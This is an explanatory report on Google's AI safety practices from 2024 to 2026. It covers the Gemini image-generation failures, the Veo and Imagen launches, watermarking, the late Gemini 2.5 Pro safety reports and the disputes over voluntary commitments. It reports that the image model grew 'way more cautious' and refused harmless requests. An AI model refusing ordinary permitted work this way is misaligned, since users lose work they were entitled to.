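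According to the updated technical report, Google used only 10,000 of the benchmark's harmless openings. It tracked the average toxicity score during pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from its main body of data. The average stayed at around 6%. This is not comparable to GPT-3's 50%, which is the share of openings that led to at least one toxic result in 25 attempts. A low average can also include a few very abusive answers. Google measured toxicity before the main safety training and without the product's filters, so the result was useful to the developers but is poor evidence of how the released chatbot behaved.

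### The paused images of people

At the start of February 2024, Google added an image generator to its chatbot. Within three weeks, its pictures of people had gone viral for historical inaccuracy. They showed people of various ethnicities and often played down or left out white people, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. On 22 February, Google stopped the chatbot from generating images of people. The next day a senior vice president, Prabhakar Raghavan, apologised and explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

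Raghavan gave two causes, quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become "way more cautious" over time and refused harmless requests. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted it to refuse images of any particular group, as Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024) reported. His explanation is believable because excessive precautions against stereotypes and offensive pictures would likely produce both faults.

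The safety tests in the technical report could not have caught this, because they examined Gemini's text output. Google had built the image feature on a separate model, Imagen 2, according to Raghavan's post, quoted by the technology news site Thurrott. Testers should have found the faults during product-level red-teaming, when they try the finished feature before launch. If they checked only whether the pictures showed a range of people, the feature would have passed. They also needed to try requests where a range would be wrong, such as a portrait of a medieval English king, and harmless requests that the chatbot should accept. Neither kind of test takes specialist skill, and ordinary users soon found both problems.

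Google's written policies may also have contributed. One guideline for Gemini called for content that "reflects our global user base", which is sensible for a picture of a doctor but not for one of a particular historical event. If Google applied a similar rule to images without exceptions, testers could have marked the faulty pictures as correct. Raghavan's account is compatible with this but does not establish which instructions the testers followed.

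A trial with a few thousand outside users would probably have exposed the problem before the public saw it. Google was at least able to pause pictures of people without withdrawing the whole chatbot, and a staged release needs that kind of control. According to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*, Google took the feature back for more internal testing and warned that even a corrected version might sometimes produce inaccurate images.

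## Releases from 2024 to 2026: video generators and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google announced two new generators at its developer conference on 14 May 2024, less than three months after it stopped its chatbot from making pictures of people. Veo makes video clips from written descriptions, and Imagen 3 makes still images. Collins wrote Google's launch post, *New generative media models and tools, built with and for creators*, with Douglas Eck, a senior research director, according to VentureBeat.

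### Collins's posts on Veo and Imagen

Collins and Eck opened both models only to "select creators", who could apply through a waitlist. The creators used Veo in VideoFX, an experimental tool that Iljic and Yim (2024) announced the same day in *Introducing VideoFX, plus new features for ImageFX and MusicFX*. 9to5Google reported that applicants filled in a trusted-tester form, and that Google checked the forms on a rolling basis and admitted those it trusted. Access was much more restricted than under Bard's waitlist, which had let some people in within hours.

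The best-known tester was Donald Glover, the actor and musician, whose studio Gilga tried Veo on a film project. Collins and Eck wrote that such collaborations helped Google improve how it designs and deploys its technology. Filmmakers are good at spotting a clumsy camera movement or an actor whose face changes between shots, but they are less likely to find out how easily someone could fake a news report, because they have no reason to try.

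In the post, Collins and Eck wrote that Google had been "conducting safety tests, applying filters, setting guardrails" and had put its safety teams at the centre of development. This one sentence is the fullest description of precautions in the posts and remarks that carry Collins's name after 2023. They did not explain what the tests covered or what the filters blocked. They were more specific about watermarks, promising that every video Veo made in VideoFX would carry one from that day.

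Imagen 3 rolled out in August 2024, according to Fortune (2024), about three months after its preview began. Veo took longer, and people still had to join a waitlist to use Veo 2 in VideoFX when Google announced it on 16 December 2024. Two of Collins's colleagues, van den Oord and Roman (2024), gave the clearest defence of this slow pace in *State-of-the-art video and image generation with Veo 2 and Imagen 3*. They wrote that Google had been "intentionally measured in growing Veo's availability" so that it could find and fix quality and safety problems.

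Collins did not sign that post, but he spoke to TechCrunch about Veo 2. Digital Trends' *Google strikes back with an answer to OpenAI’s Sora launch* (2024) quotes him as saying that Google would "continue to iterate based on feedback from users" over the coming months. He was also frank about the model's faults, as he had been about hallucination a year earlier, saying that Veo 2 lost track of complicated instructions in long clips and had trouble keeping a character looking the same. These faults all concern quality, and he doesn't discuss misuse in the quoted remarks.

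Safety was probably not the only reason for the limits. Veo 2 could make clips minutes long in 4K resolution, but VideoFX capped them at eight seconds and 720p, which saves a lot of computing. A Google spokesperson told reporters that business customers would get the model on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, once the company could scale it up. The eight-second cap does make a long fake harder to produce, though anyone can join short clips together.

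Collins (2025) was the sole author of the next launch post, *Fuel your creativity with new generative media models and tools*, dated 20 May 2025. Veo 3 could generate pictures and sound, including dialogue between characters. Collins announced that American subscribers to Google's Ultra plan could use it that day in the Gemini app and in Flow, a new filmmaking tool. Business customers could use it on Vertex AI. Imagen 4 went straight into the Gemini app and Google's office software.

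Collins mentioned no private preview for either model. Access to Veo 3 was limited by country and subscription, but Google can't tell from either whether a person can be trusted with the tool. Requiring a subscription still slows the spread of a problem, because it limits the number of users and links each one to an account.

The 2025 post also leaves out the safety tests, filters and guardrails that Collins and Eck had listed a year before. Collins wrote instead that Google had worked with the creative industries to shape its models "responsibly", and he described its watermarking. Google had not necessarily dropped the other precautions. Its *Veo 3 Tech Report* applies the company's general rules on harmful content to the model and considers harm that users do not intend, such as when a person asks for a video of a civil conflict and gets extreme gore. But a generator that adds convincing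 speech is more useful to a forger than a silent one, so readers had more reason to want the safety information that Collins left out.

### What a watermark can do

SynthID, the watermark in both posts, is a signal that people cannot see or hear but a detector can find. In an image, one program makes tiny changes to the pixels, and a second, trained together with the first, looks for the resulting pattern. In text, SynthID slightly shifts a language model's odds of picking each likely next word, and a detector looks for the resulting bias over a long passage.

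Collins wrote that Google had watermarked more than 10 billion images, videos, audio files and texts since 2023. He also announced SynthID Detector, a website where people can upload a file and learn whether all or part of it has the watermark.

The mark is useful evidence when a detector finds it. When a detector finds nothing, the file may still come from another company's generator, or heavy editing may have damaged the signal. An invisible mark also doesn't help viewers who don't check a clip, and Bard's "Google it" button had the same weakness. Filters, not the mark, have to restrict what the model produces, and Collins says almost nothing about them in his posts.

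### Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March to June 2025

Meanwhile, Google was moving faster with its language models. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental", its label for a model that outsiders can use but that it does not yet call finished. Google advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published no model card. Google had promoted its safety evaluations when it launched Gemini 1.0, but the newsletter Transformer pointed out that the 2.5 Pro announcement did not contain the word "safety" and called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory".

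Within days Google extended the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people according to TIME. The company said on X that it wanted the model in "more people's hands asap".

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through "pre-release testing", including assurance evaluations, and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, then head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was experimental. She said Google had already run the safety tests and would publish a model card at the production launch.

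Google had still not published a model card on 9 April, when Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compared the release with Google's past promises. They had asked Google whether the UK AI Security Institute or its American counterpart had examined the model. Google did not answer, although it had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini.

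Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. The card had a brief section on safety and was six pages long according to Fortune, or eight according to TIME. In it, Google promised a full technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available and, soon, a separate report on dangerous capabilities. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the information on safety evaluations "meager". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion that the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

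On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific evaluations. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made significant but not yet dangerous gains in areas including hacking, and it mentioned unnamed "third-party external testers". A longer report followed in late June. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, none of the reports up to then named the testers or disclosed whether any government had taken part.

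Doshi and unnamed spokespeople defended Google publicly throughout. Collins, who was promoting Veo 3 and Imagen 4 during the same months, was not among those quoted.

### What Google had promised

The critics relied mainly on two sets of voluntary commitments. Google made the first at the White House in July 2023, with other leading AI companies. It covers models more powerful than any released by then, and the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* lists GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2 for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly within that scope, as Nolan and Kahn wrote, and Google would have had difficulty arguing otherwise because it was advertising the model as ahead of its rivals.

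The second set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies agreed to at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) dates them to 21 May 2024. Between the two sets, in October 2023, Google had also accepted a G7 code of conduct, with a similar promise to report publicly on what its advanced systems can and cannot do.

| Commitment | What Google promised | What it did with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
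|---|---|---|
| White House, testing | Internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases in scope | Reported internal tests before release; first mentioned outside testers after 34 days |
| White House, reporting | A report on each significant new public release, with safety evaluations, limitations and results of adversarial testing | Brief card after 22 days; specific evaluations after 34 days |
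| Seoul, commitment I | Assess risks before deployment, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Reported internal tests before release; gave the model to the UK institute only afterwards |
| Seoul, commitment VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks | Did not answer reporters in April; named testers in August |

The passages on reporting require publication but set no deadline, so a strict reader could say that Google published late without breaking its commitments. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI, allows for this reading and accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of commitment I, because the company said it had assessed the model before releasing it.

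PauseAI's charge on commitment VIII is stronger. Because the commitment includes the words "if at all", Google could have kept it by replying that no government had tested the model. The commitment exempts information that would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Naming a government institute seems unlikely to do either, and Google later gave the name to TIME.

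Google's White House promise of external red-teaming has had less attention. In April, Doshi and the spokespeople described internal tests. In August, Google named three outside groups besides the UK institute (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and said the institute had received the model only after its release on 25 March. TIME's account doesn't date the other three groups' work. If they also began after the release, the public had Gemini 2.5 Pro before any outside tester did, and Google broke its promise, which is more serious than publishing late.

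### Whether an experimental model counts as released

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI's British branch published an open letter from 60 parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive (TIME, *Inside Google DeepMind's Reshuffle After CEO Demis Hassabis Steps Aside*, 2026). The signatories came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a digital rights campaigner. They called the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" (PauseAI UK, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis*, 2025).

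They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models, and to name each model's outside testers and give the dates of their tests. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models went through "rigorous safety checks", including some by the UK institute.

The request about deployment is central to the dispute because nearly all the promises take effect at a "release" or a "deployment", and the passages quoted in the dispute define neither word. A company that opens access to a model in stages can choose which stage to call the release. Doshi counted the production launch as the release. She said Google shows an experimental model to a limited group, collects their feedback, improves the model and then documents the finished version. The parliamentarians consider a model deployed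 once it is one that "anyone on the internet can use".

Doshi's account makes sense for a small trial. Developers change a model while they test it, so a card written at the start may soon be wrong. A few hundred testers who know what they agreed to also don't need the same assurances as the public. OpenAI, Google and others have run previews this way with little complaint.

But by the time Doshi spoke, Google had given all its free users access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of the harm that a faulty model could do was already possible. That the model was unfinished is also a poor reason for the delay. Google said it had completed its safety tests before 25 March, so it could have published the results then with a warning that the model might change. It did much the same on 16 April, when it issued a card for a version still labelled "Preview", which PauseAI describes as essentially the same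 model.

The number of users and how Google chose them are therefore a better guide to whether a model has been released than its label. Google's Frontier Safety Framework similarly makes an exception for a few trusted testers, though that exception concerns when Google must test, not when it must publish.

Some of the criticism went too far. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, compared Google to a carmaker that asks the public to report back when the brakes fail. But Google said that it had tested the model, and nobody has shown that it had not. It withheld the evidence for several weeks, and without it neither the public nor a government could tell a well-tested model from a badly tested one. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made the point more carefully, telling Nolan and Kahn that responsible research means being "transparent about the capabilities of the system".

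Other companies also delayed safety reports or did not publish them. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one on its Deep Research tool, and by late August xAI had published none for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Fortune noted that OpenAI declined to write a report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Doshi's argument works the same way. Both companies had promised reports for a certain kind of event, then decided for themselves that the event had not taken place.

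The British government did not challenge Google's reading. In July 2025 a member of parliament asked how ministers had assessed Google's compliance. Feryal Clark, then a minister in the technology department, answered that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's plans to publish safety cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She did not say whether Google had complied. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation.

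### From Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google's next major release, Gemini 3, did better by the critics' standards. Google published a model card at launch, gave the UK institute early access and identified its outside evaluators. This was much of what the parliamentarians had asked for, although Google still has not committed to a timetable for future reports. The pressure may have helped, but Google was also deepening its ties with the institute for other reasons. Fortune (2025) reported that in December the two expanded a research partnership on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models and on AI's effects on people's emotions and jobs.

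In autumn 2026 Google returned to restricted access for its strongest models, starting with Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September. Google again released the safety report after the first users had access, but this time it had chosen those users, so Doshi's reasoning from 2025 fits this release much better. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October, also for selected users only. It ranked first on the index of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, nine points above Argon.

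On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). In the winter of 2023, Google had held back Gemini Ultra alone for nine weeks. The faster pace is not proof of careless work, because developers can test several models at once and a model that closely resembles an earlier one needs less new testing. It does leave less time to learn from one group of users before the next model is released. Carbon's nine-point gain over Argon in four weeks suggests that Google could not rely only on what it had learned about the older model.
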